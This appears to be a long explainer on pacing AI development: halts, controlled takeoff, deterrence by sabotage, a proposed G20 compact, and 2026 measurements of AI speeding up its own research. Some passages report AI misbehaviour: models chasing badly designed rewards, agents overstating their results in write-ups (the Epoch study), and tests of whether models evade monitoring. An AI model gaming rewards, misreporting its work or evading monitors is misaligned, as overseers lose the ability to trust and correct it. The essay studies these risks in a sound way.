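A rule against going below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) repeats Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. For example, badly designed rewards can teach an AI to chase a score instead of doing what its developers want. Companies could also use the wait to find better training methods, so progress would jump when the limit rose.

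Kaplan therefore wants to combine several measures, including tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI is speeding up research, embedded auditors, and a waiting period before a new model works on its successor. A mixture is harder to game than a single number, since a trick that improves one measure may not affect the others. It is also harder to write into a treaty, because countries have to agree on what happens when the measures conflict. The computer scientist Boaz Barak hopes to keep people in control by using AI to monitor AI. Mowshowitz reports in *Being Against Handoverism* that Barak also needs a cap on the rate of progress but knows no good way to set one.

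### The case for stopping instead

Some people who want to slow AI down think a halt would be easier to run than a controlled takeoff. Under a global halt, companies could perhaps keep using existing models that seemed safe, but nobody could train stronger ones. An international body might also have to approve research on new algorithms. A controlled takeoff would instead let frontier research continue slowly, with closely monitored AI systems doing much of the alignment work.

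The main argument for a halt is that it is simpler to enforce. An inspector can enforce a ban on large training runs without knowing what each run will produce. An official who oversees a controlled takeoff has to judge how safe each run is, and nobody has a reliable way of doing that. Companies will argue over every borderline case, and in time the officials may come to serve the companies they regulate. Common Dreams quotes Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, who fear that under Amodei's plan companies would continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

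A halt is also an obvious point for rivals to agree on. If a treaty allows ten large training runs a year, each side can ask for an eleventh, and the other has no clear reason to refuse. Asking for one run when none are allowed is much harder to present as a minor adjustment. Kaplan's findings weaken this advantage somewhat, since negotiators would have to define "large" and then keep lowering that threshold as algorithms improve.

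Stopping would also help the people who judge whether an AI is safe. A company that is losing customers to a rival has a strong motive to find ambiguous test results reassuring. Without that competition, it could wait for better evidence. A controlled takeoff could provide the same benefit by letting an outside body that controls the chips make the judgment, but most national proposals leave companies competing between approvals.

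Critics of a halt usually reply that no government will agree to stop. Supporters answer that a global controlled takeoff is hardly easier, because both plans begin with the world's powers handing over control of their AI chips. Leaders frightened enough to do that might also be willing to stop. It would also be unfair to compare a working halt with a controlled takeoff that only appears to work. These are good points about the global plan, but a country can adopt Amodei's waiting period without persuading anyone else to give up chips.

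A more specific reply is that leaders might secretly continue the research during a halt because they hope to live longer. Many experts think that alignment is achievable, and most leaders are old enough that a long halt could make them miss the medical advances they hope AI will bring. They might accept a considerable risk of disaster for a chance at a much longer life. On this view, it would be better to let one American and one Chinese project proceed in the open and to share the benefits widely. Supporters of a halt correctly respond that secret projects would undermine a controlled takeoff too, but a country with a legal project has less reason to start a secret one.

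It is also unclear whether selfish leaders would take the gamble. Most people would refuse a 5% chance of destroying the world in return for a better life, even without considering distant generations, and many would refuse simply because their children would be at risk. Most people also don't expect AI to extend their lives, though leaders who took the dangers of superintelligence seriously enough to halt it might take its potential benefits seriously too.

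A harder problem for a halt is how it ends. New leaders may take office, the balance of power may shift, and better algorithms may make secret projects easier to hide. In a reply to backslashN's post, another LessWrong user concluded that cheaper training means a pause can't last as long as its planners hoped. If theory and small experiments still improved algorithms by 50% a year during a ten-year halt, a developer who restarted with the same chips would be about 58 times as efficient, and the rest of the takeoff could happen very quickly. A controlled takeoff would release these gains gradually.

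A halt is therefore most useful if people can make good use of the time without stronger AI. A long halt would help most if alignment needs much better theory, or if amplified human researchers could solve it, and would help less if researchers have to learn from each new generation of models. Amodei's claim that researchers still have a great deal to learn from current models also supports a short halt followed by a controlled takeoff, although he rejects a pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to get ahead.

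A failed campaign for a halt may still slow AI development, while a failed attempt at a controlled takeoff may look much like the present race. Some people therefore say publicly that they would prefer a halt, even though they expect it to be politically impossible. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until federal regulations are in place.

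### Deterrence without an agreement

If rivals can't agree on a pace, they may still be able to deter one another from racing. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

They were most worried about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of AI research. If thousands of copies of an AI researcher made progress ten times faster, people could not follow the research closely enough to check each new system, and control methods that worked on early systems might fail on later ones. Stopping to investigate would give a rival time to catch up, so a country racing at full speed would probably continue past warning signs.

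If such a project succeeds, its owner may dominate every other country, and if it escapes control, everyone may suffer. Rivals therefore have a strong motive to sabotage it first. They could steal information, corrupt training runs through cyberattacks, disrupt a data centre's power supply or, in the worst case, bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. No country would attempt a recursion at full speed because it would expect the others to sabotage the project.

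They suggested making the standoff safer by spelling out which actions would provoke which responses, building data centres far from cities, and allowing more inspection. Countries could later attempt a slow recursion under joint supervision and agree to share the benefits. Deterrence would then be a way to reach a controlled takeoff even if countries didn't trust each other at the start.

The main criticism is that the standoff would be far less stable than nuclear deterrence. A country can recognise a nuclear attack, and it can hide enough missiles in submarines to ensure it can retaliate afterwards. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, when the evidence is still unclear, because no visible line separates using AI to help with research from letting it do the research alone. A country may therefore act too late if it waits for proof, or attack a harmless project and start a war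 if it acts early.

The risk of a mistaken attack would accumulate as long as the standoff lasted. If there is a 5% chance each year that one side attacks because it has misread the other's research, the chance of at least one such attack in ten years is about 40%. The threat of sabotage also encourages countries to hide or fortify their data centres, which makes their intentions harder to read. Better algorithms make this worse by allowing smaller projects, which are easier to hide and to move after an attack.

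Defenders reply that governments often deter one another under uncertainty. A serious attempt at superintelligence would probably still involve large data centres and many employees, and spies could learn about it from either. Even unreliable sabotage might delay a project enough to make racing unattractive. This is plausible while progress takes months or years. But the response has to be faster than the recursion, and a recursion that takes weeks could be over before a government had decided what its intelligence reports meant.

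### The Manchester Compact

The British government hopes for an open agreement instead. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" among the G20, a group of the world's largest economies that Britain will lead in 2027. The compact's core principle is that humans must always keep control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* lists four "guardrails": people could tell when AI was going wrong and step in, developers would report risks and incidents, independent experts could check the developers' work, and the public could trust that AI was a force for good.

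Burnham was responding partly to a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. The institute also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

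The four guardrails would help check compliance, but they don't yet include a speed limit or a trigger for slowing down. A developer could report every incident promptly and still accelerate. The institute plans to publish proposals for international standards, which could supply some of these details. Countries could also accept the principle of human control but disagree about whether someone who approves an AI's research without understanding it is really in control.

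The United States would probably have to take part, since it has the leading companies. The Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes Trump as writing in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Alberto reports that China's Global Times dismissed Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. A British proposal might be easier for Beijing to accept than one from an American company that also wants to restrict China's access to chips.

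The leaders are due to consider the compact in November 2027. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is developing AI about twice as quickly as a year ago. At that pace, the company would make two years of progress at its earlier rate before anyone signed. Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait until the summit to act.

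## Does an unpredictable process have to be an unstable one?

Nobody can forecast AI's development in detail, but a process can be impossible to forecast and still stay within a known range, and even a perfectly predictable one can grow out of control. This weakens the objection that people who try to pace AI seem to have no reason to expect the result to stay benign if they can't foresee what AI systems will do once those systems design their own successors.

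### Unpredictable paths and known ranges

Biologists use a simple rule to study how animal populations rise and crash:

x → 3.9x(1 − x)

Here x is this year's population as a share of an upper limit, and the rule gives next year's. A small population almost quadruples, while a crowded one runs out of food. Suppose one population starts at 0.5 and another at 0.5001.

| Year | Starting at 0.5 | Starting at 0.5001 |
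|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| 20 | 0.328 | 0.331 |
| 25 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 28 | 0.840 | 0.618 |
| 30 | 0.973 | 0.284 |

A forecast whose starting value was off by 0.0001 would be nearly right for twenty years but badly wrong by the thirtieth. Errors grow by more than 60% a year on average, so measuring the starting value a hundred times more precisely usually adds only about nine years of accurate forecasts.

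The range is still easy to work out. Since x(1 − x) is never more than a quarter, the population never exceeds 0.975, and the worst crash takes it from 0.975 to 0.095. Both populations stay between these limits forever. The range is therefore stable, even though small disturbances to the path grow and make the path unstable.

Predictability and stability are therefore separate properties, and all four combinations exist.

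| | Stays within a range | Leaves any range |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | A hot drink cools to room temperature | An unpaid debt at 20% interest grows sixfold in ten years |
| Unpredictable | The populations above, or the weather | A walker tosses a coin before each step to choose left or right |

The walker is typically about 10 steps from the start after 100 tosses and about 100 steps away after 10,000. It will eventually pass any marker, however distant.

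A takeoff could resemble any of these. Ability that doubles every year, and returns to that pace after each disturbance, is predictable and stable. With k = 1.1, the equation behind the argument that self-improvement must stall or explode is predictable and unstable, since it gives the exact date of the runaway. The lead in AI might pass unpredictably between companies without any of them getting far ahead. And if each generation of AI added a small random error to its goals and nobody repaired it, the goals would wander like the walker.

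### A wall or a fog

In 1993 Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unimaginable millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations reached it in the near future. His choice of the word "singularity" reflects this unpredictability. Vinge explained in 2005 that a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity is lost, and nothing has to become infinite there. In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly, which is why he called what lies beyond it intrinsically less knowable.

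Vinge sometimes put the claim much more strongly, comparing people trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand people. When critics challenged this in 1998, he admitted he had no "killer argument" for it, though his intuition still favoured it. He was more confident of the milder claim that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

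Neither version implies that the result would be bad. Vinge wrote that a Singularity did not rule out the destruction of humanity, but he did not infer destruction from unpredictability. He even thought that speculating about what superhumans might be like would be a matter of life and death in a soft takeoff. In a 2008 interview, *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he suggested that his point about unintelligibility might not matter if people became smarter along the way. A slow transition would make that more likely, though it would do little for people who could not or would not keep up.

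The critics were responding to Robin Hanson, who asked 34 people for comments for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* and received 13. In his own comment, Hanson saw the view of the future fading into a fog of possibilities, as it always has, rather than ending at a wall. He argued that goldfish can't understand people because goldfish can't think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and had learned a great deal about quantum computers within a few years of taking them seriously. After reading the reply, Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable".

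Fog describes the population example better than a wall does, because the forecast gets worse gradually. People can still plan as far as they can see and then look again, but how far ahead they can see depends on how quickly the process moves. A forecast that holds for twenty rounds of AI development covers less than three weeks if each round takes a day, so even Hanson's fog could feel like a wall in a fast takeoff.

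Hal Finney, a programmer, took the comparison with animals more literally than Vinge had. In an email debate with colleagues, he pointed out that insects do predict some human behaviour. Butterflies treat people as possible threats and fly away, which is often right, and lice and cockroaches have thrived alongside humans. People might likewise predict the superhuman behaviour that matters to them without understanding the thinking behind it. This is a good reply to the claim that nothing is predictable. But a butterfly that avoids every net can still lose its meadow to a car park, and people who can predict some superhuman behaviour might still fail to predict the behaviour that kills them.

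### Ruling things out

Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, argued in 1998 that a prediction doesn't have to be certain to be useful. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody knew for sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it would have been silly to give them equal chances. Forecasters can also exclude some outcomes. Relativity gives no reason to think that even a superintelligence could send signals faster than light. In 1982 physicists showed, using only facts available since the 1920s, that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state. So people can discover new limits on future technology without knowing what the technology will be.

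Vinge accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that even superhuman minds could not reach. But these limits are far too wide to show whether a soft Singularity would stay stable, just as knowing that a population stays below 0.975 doesn't show whether it will survive the winter. No law of physics prevents an AI from taking over the world's factories or a dictator from using AI to rule forever. Nielsen was unsure how much anyone could say about social, political and economic institutions, where a defender of a soft Singularity would most need a limit.

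### Futures that settle

Nick Bostrom thought people might predict where the world would end up without predicting how it would get there. He also objected that if nobody could know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well, because no action today would have foreseeable consequences.

Bostrom's alternative was the *track hypothesis*, which he first sent to a mailing list in *Attractors and Values* (Bostrom, 1997). The fuller version in *Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom, 1997) starts from the fact that technology helps people make the world fit their desires. Eventually it will also let them change their desires to the ones they would prefer to have. If influential agents share only a few of these preferences about what to desire, civilisation has only a few *attractors*, states toward which it moves from many different starting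 points. Once on a track toward one of them, civilisation would be unlikely to leave it without a major outside disturbance.

Bostrom illustrated this with what he called a somewhat ludicrous story. Any civilisation like ours develops one of two religions, A or B, with roughly equal probability. Whichever appears is so good at winning and keeping converts that it takes over the Earth, then turns as much of the universe as it can into monuments to its god. Anyone who knows this pattern can predict that one of the religions will win, but nobody can predict which one or when. In a message the same year, *Re: After the Singularity*, Bostrom (1997) suggested that the preferences of influential people in the society that builds the first superintelligence might determine the real outcome.

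If this is right, the future could be much more stable than the objection assumes. But stability helps only if the attractor is a good one. Bostrom's list of candidates includes maximum pleasure and the average of what people today would want to want, but also maximum reproduction and annihilation. Annihilation would be extremely stable, and Bostrom noted that involuntary annihilation is a plausible outcome even though nobody values it.

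Settling firmly also makes early mistakes harder to correct. A simple equation with two attractors is

dx/dt = x − x³

Any positive starting value moves toward 1 and any negative one toward −1. Suppose 1 is a good future and −1 a bad one. Starts of 0.01 and −0.01 are almost identical, but after 5.3 units of time they reach 0.9 and −0.9. A push of just over 0.01 at the start would have moved the second path to the good side, but once the path is at −0.9, it takes a push of more than 0.9, about ninety times as large. So a future can be very unstable while its direction is still open and very stable afterwards, and the objection and Bostrom's reply could both be correct about different periods.

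The hypothesis also assumes that powerful agents keep their deepest goals while they change everything else, which designers of goal-preserving architectures are trying to achieve. It assumes too that competition doesn't force the agents to give those goals up. These assumptions are disputed in other versions of the objection. Even someone who knew which value would win might not know what the world would look like, because it could be very hard to work out, for example, which arrangement of matter contains the most pleasure.

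### How large the target is

The objection can use unpredictability more carefully. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky wrote that he distrusted growth equations because real self-improvement would include sudden jumps, bottlenecks and insights, and recursion would amplify "even small roughnesses in the trajectory". Goetz asked why Yudkowsky didn't simply say that he didn't know what would happen. Goetz argued that someone who can't make quantitative predictions can't call a soft takeoff unlikely, or say that the takeoff might last an hour or a day but not six months.

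Yudkowsky answered that predicting a path and estimating the size of a target are different problems. For example, astronomers may be unable to say exactly where the asteroid Apophis will go, but they can calculate the size of the *keyhole*, the small region of space it would have to pass through to hit the Earth later. If the asteroid could be anywhere along a line 1,000 kilometres long, and the keyhole is one kilometre wide, the chance of a hit is about one in a thousand. Similarly, he thought nobody could predict which goals a badly designed AI would end up with, but one could predict that they would miss the small set of goals that is good for people.

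This answers Goetz's logical point. A casino can expect to make money this year without predicting any spin of the wheel. But the calculation works only if the process is about equally likely to land anywhere, or if the forecaster knows where it is more likely to land. The population that starts at 0.5 is above 0.9 in nine of its first thirty years, although that region is only a tenth of the interval from 0 to 1. It never enters the region below 0.09, which is nearly as large.

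Later critics have objected to such reasoning about AI on similar grounds. *Counting arguments in AI safety* uses a puzzle about a random chord, a straight line joining two points on a circle. The chance that the chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is a half, a third or a quarter, depending on how the chord is drawn, so treating every possibility as equally likely gives no definite answer. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares counting possible AIs to a creationist argument that working proteins are too rare to have arisen by chance. Working proteins are rare, but evolution doesn't search at random. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* rejects the argument that AIs will probably scheme against people because there are more possible schemers than honest systems.

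Neural networks show how counting possible outcomes can mislead. Far more settings of a large network fit its training data and fail on new data than do well on both, yet training usually finds settings that work. It would still have been reasonable to worry about failure before anyone had tried. The share of possible outcomes that are good is a fair basis for a first guess when people know almost nothing about the process, but it should count for less as they learn more.

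Nobody is steering the asteroid, but developers are trying to steer AI, much as Fermi's team kept its reactor within a very narrow range. The size of the target therefore matters less than whether developers can see an error and correct it in time.

A forecast of only the end of a process can be right, but it is also much harder to trust if no one can test it beforehand. An astronomer who knows that an asteroid will hit the Earth can usually say where telescopes will find it next month. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that a more recent argument by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, that AIs built with methods like today's would kill everyone, offers no theory that anyone could test.

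### What each side still has to show

Unpredictability does have some effect on the danger. Suppose people can live well with any outcome between −10 and 10 on some scale, the best forecast is 0, and errors follow a bell curve. The chance of ending up outside that range is about 5% if the standard deviation is 5, and 32% if it is 10. But when the forecast is already a disaster, more uncertainty can improve the odds. With a forecast of 20, raising the standard deviation from 5 to 20 increases the chance of an acceptable outcome from 2% to 24%.

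A supporter of the objection therefore needs a reason to think either that the process will probably end outside the acceptable range or that the spread of possible outcomes will keep growing. Self-amplifying research, goal drift or selection for greedy systems would each be such a reason if it operated faster than people could correct it. Being unable to predict the outcome doesn't show that any of them would operate that fast.

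A defender of a soft Singularity has to show that the bounds are narrow enough for people to live within. The animal population never leaves its range, but in its second year it falls from 0.975 to 0.095, a loss of nine tenths of the animals. A takeoff with swings that large would not be benign, even if it stayed within its bounds.

The bounds also have to hold when the process changes. If the 3.9 in the population rule rises by about 5%, to 4.1, the safe range disappears. A population starting at 0.5 then overshoots the limit in its first year and dies out in its second. Self-improving AI would keep changing the rules of its own development, so a range that holds for this year's systems may not hold for their successors.

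## What has been measured about AI speeding up AI research

Several measurements from 2026 bear on whether AI research already amplifies itself. In Burtsev's model, that depends on how much improvements in AI raise research productivity (the gain), how much of that benefit carries over to the next model, and how quickly further progress gets harder. The time each loop takes affects only how soon any amplification shows. Most of the published evidence is about how fast AI is improving overall, which is easier to observe.

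### Anthropic's doubled pace

The evaluation organisation METR had the closest look at a leading company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

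The main published evidence is an index that combines many test scores into one number. Anthropic's models have improved on it 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including the newer internal models makes it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could argue this.

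METR got results from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable ways of analysing the data, and 1.4 when it included every developer's models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

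Outsiders can't settle these questions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a real danger, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement for the most important conclusions.

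METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. But companies also use computing power to test ideas, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will want to give them more of it. Tadepalli uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

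progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

If AI doubles the effective labour and the company doubles its computing power, progress doubles, with labour contributing a factor of 1.46 and computing power a factor of 1.37. With this correction, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration.

An estimate that counts the chips separately is more useful to a regulator who wants to slow the company down, because the regulator can restrict chips. For finding out whether the loop amplifies itself, it is better to include the chips in the loop if the money for them comes from AI.

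METR's figure therefore combines the gain, the share that survives, rising difficulty and any change in outside inputs, but does not separate them. The assessment gives some indication of the delay. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased models finished training in July, in August–September and in September–October. If each had helped to build the next, one cycle of the loop would take only a month or two. But the runs may have overlapped, and nothing published shows how much any of the models contributed to its successor.

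### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that the company meets it if it observes *or expects* progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It did not claim to have observed the required acceleration from current models.

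Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already passed the threshold. The disagreement may be partly about the baseline. If progress was unusually slow from March 2024 to October 2025, Anthropic could now be progressing twice as fast as it did then, but less than twice as fast as it did at its earlier best.

Anthropic's expectation deserves some weight because the company has seen the evidence it redacted, but it is not a measurement of the gain or of any other part of the loop. Including expectations in a safety threshold also makes sense, since a company that waited for clear proof of a rapid acceleration might get it too late.

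### Why a faster trend isn't enough

AI progress had nearly doubled its pace once before, and a change in training methods fits that case better than a self-amplifying loop. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best score on its capabilities index started rising 90% faster in April 2024. This was roughly when developers began to use much more reinforcement learning and to train models to reason at length before answering. In another analysis by Epoch AI, three of four measures of ability sped up around then. On the fourth, models had only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that the new training had not focused on. So the pace of progress can nearly double without a self-amplifying loop, and the speed-up may be limited to tasks that suit the new training method.

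Even an acceleration that comes entirely from AI doesn't show that the loop amplifies itself. In Burtsev's model without a delay, the pace of progress, v, changes according to

growth rate of v = u − σv + gv

where u is how fast outside inputs, such as staff and money, raise research output. As before, σ is the hardening, g is the gain that survives, and R is g/σ. Before AI helps, g is zero, and the pace is steady if outside inputs grow just fast enough to offset rising difficulty. When AI starts to help, the pace rises. If R is below 1, it settles at 1/(1 − R) times its old value.

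With R = 0.5, the pace settles at twice the old one. A loop in which every disturbance fades can therefore double the speed of research for as long as outside inputs keep growing. If Anthropic's pace has already settled, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to values of R from 0.23 to 0.67. If the pace is still rising, R is higher and could be above 1.

The table compares two invented companies that both start using AI for research in year 0. In company A, difficulty rises quickly (σ = 1) and outside inputs grow quickly to match. In company B, difficulty and outside inputs both grow more slowly (σ = 0.6).

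| Year | Pace of company A, R = 0.8 | Pace of company B, R = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 12 |
| 4 | 4.7 | infinite |
| Long run | 5 | |

After a year, an evaluator would find that AI had doubled both companies' pace. Company A is heading for a higher but steady speed, and company B for a runaway. (With a fixed delay in the loop, B's speed would never become infinite, but it would still run away.) B runs away despite getting less help from AI, with a gain of 0.66 compared with A's 0.8, because its research gets harder more slowly. To tell the two apart in year 1, the evaluator would need to know how fast outside inputs were growing, or to estimate separately the gain and how quickly research gets harder, over several generations of models.

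### OpenAI's pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Jakub Pachocki, published by OpenAI in November 2026, reports the pretraining loss of the company's models on a fixed sample of its own code that they did not train on. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a 2026 model that began solving major problems in mathematics. Using natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gives the right next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means a probability of about 47%.

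Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. But AI was also improving during the years when the loss fell slowly. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they were nearly three years apart. During that time OpenAI was improving its models through reinforcement learning, which the loss does not measure. The sevenfold figure therefore applies to pretraining and exaggerates the change in AI progress as a whole.

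OpenAI's Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation, though AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) similarly suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and had spare computing power to use. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this, but thinks other explanations should have to improve on it.

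Suppose a company's research could lower its model's loss by 0.05 a year, but training problems limit the drop to 0.01. After two years, 0.08 of the possible improvement is still unrealized. If the company fixes the problems and gains that 0.08 over the next year, along with the usual 0.05 from that year's research, the loss falls by 0.13. That is thirteen times as fast as before, even though its researchers never sped up.

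The measurement may also be distorted. Models divide text into tokens differently, which can change the loss, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape might be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubted this but accepted that it was possible, partly because OpenAI tested the models on a small sample.

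The record is still valuable because it covers several years with the same test. It measures the pace of one part of AI research but not the gain, and it doesn't measure rising difficulty well. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the loss has an unknown minimum above zero. Near that minimum, the loss would fall more slowly even if each small drop made a model much more capable.

OpenAI had given its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before the upgrade to a loss of about 0.76 brought a rush of solutions. Pachocki thinks pretraining research could see a similar "avalanche" as soon as 2027, because researchers in the field have sometimes missed simple ideas for years. The comparison has some force, but Pachocki acknowledges that a training method needs experiments, whereas a mathematician can check a proof by reading it. If gains can arrive this suddenly, earlier measurements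 may be of little use for predicting them.

### How much AI helps researchers

The most direct evidence on the gain comes from people who use AI in their work, and their estimates vary widely. In informal polls, Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model said on average that it made them about twelve times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered quickly and an individual's speedup isn't the same as the company's.

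As a rough check, Greenblatt's formula implies that twelve times the labour, with the same computing power, would make progress almost four times as fast (12^0.55 = 3.9), about double METR's estimate for Anthropic. Doubling the pace would take only 3.5 times the labour. So either the employees were too optimistic, or something other than labour was holding the research back.

Anthropic also reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. One assumption is that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful if AI makes long programs easy to write. Others at METR disagreed with the conclusion, and METR (2026) warned in July that it is hard to infer research productivity from the amount of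 code.

Experiments ought to be more reliable than polls or counts of code, but AI's popularity has made them hard to run. In a study that began in August 2025, METR (2026) recruited 47 new software developers in addition to ten from an earlier experiment. For the new recruits, the estimated speedup from AI was only about 4%, and the data were also consistent with no effect. METR still thinks AI probably sped developers up, because the developers and tasks that stood to gain most were less likely to be included. The participants were open-source programmers using the AI of 2025, so the result is weak evidence about what happens inside Anthropic now.

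All these figures measure how much AI helps at a particular moment, whereas Burtsev's gain is how much *more* a slightly better AI would help. For example, if one model makes researchers four times as productive and a much better successor makes them 4.2 times as productive, the help is large but the gain is small. The best evidence would come from carefully measuring the same research teams with successive models. The two Anthropic polls roughly do this, but they use the weakest method.

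Evidence from inside OpenAI suggests that AI's ability to do real work may be growing more slowly than test scores imply. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looks at the length of tasks that the company's AI can complete in real use with an 80% chance of success. From June to October 2026, this length grew far more slowly than extrapolations from benchmarks had predicted. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark right or wrong. The data cover only a few months at one company, and Anthropic has not published anything as detailed. Still, they are evidence against assuming that a rise in benchmark scores translates directly into a gain for research.

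### How much AI research survives checking

An AI's work can speed up the next round of AI research only if it is good enough to use. METR's *Notes* summarises a study of software changes that recent AI agents wrote and that passed all the automatic tests. The projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. A company that counted every passing change as progress would overestimate the share that maintainers would accept by about a factor of two, at least for ordinary programming.

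The results are worse when agents have to do the research themselves. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their results don't show that they could have invented it.

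Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions that human researchers had already worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. As in Epoch's findings, the agents could write the code and run the experiments but had more trouble producing a result that an expert would accept. Two projects are far too few to estimate a success rate.

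Anthropic could have a fast loop despite these failures. METR learned that AI speeds up research there mainly by assisting people, who can choose the ideas and discard bad results. In Burtsev's terms, such a team can pass on most of AI's benefit even if no agent can finish a project alone. METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role, which would make agents' unreliability matter more.

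Overstated results are a particular problem because someone has to check them. Suppose reviewers can test 20 claimed improvements a month, and 15% of an AI's claims are right. They will find about three real improvements a month whether the AI makes a hundred claims or ten thousand. A more prolific AI adds nothing unless it also becomes more accurate or helps with the checking. Burtsev allows for this by letting the share of results that survive checking fall as AI produces more research. Neither Epoch's test nor the Kirgis study shows how this share changes from one generation of models to the next.

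### Whether research is getting harder

Rising difficulty is at least as important as the gain, and it is harder to observe. METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, computing power, experiments or data would stop Anthropic's progress over the next twelve months. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it was not confident in its final view. Even without obvious obstacles, each improvement could still take more work than the last.

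Greenblatt estimates the returns to research effort with an exponent of 0.55, which means that doubling the labour makes progress only about 46% faster if computing power stays the same. This exponent can serve as λ in the formula k = 1 + λ − β, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* takes from economics. β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. With AI doing the research on a fixed number of chips, growth would be faster than exponential if β were below 0.55.

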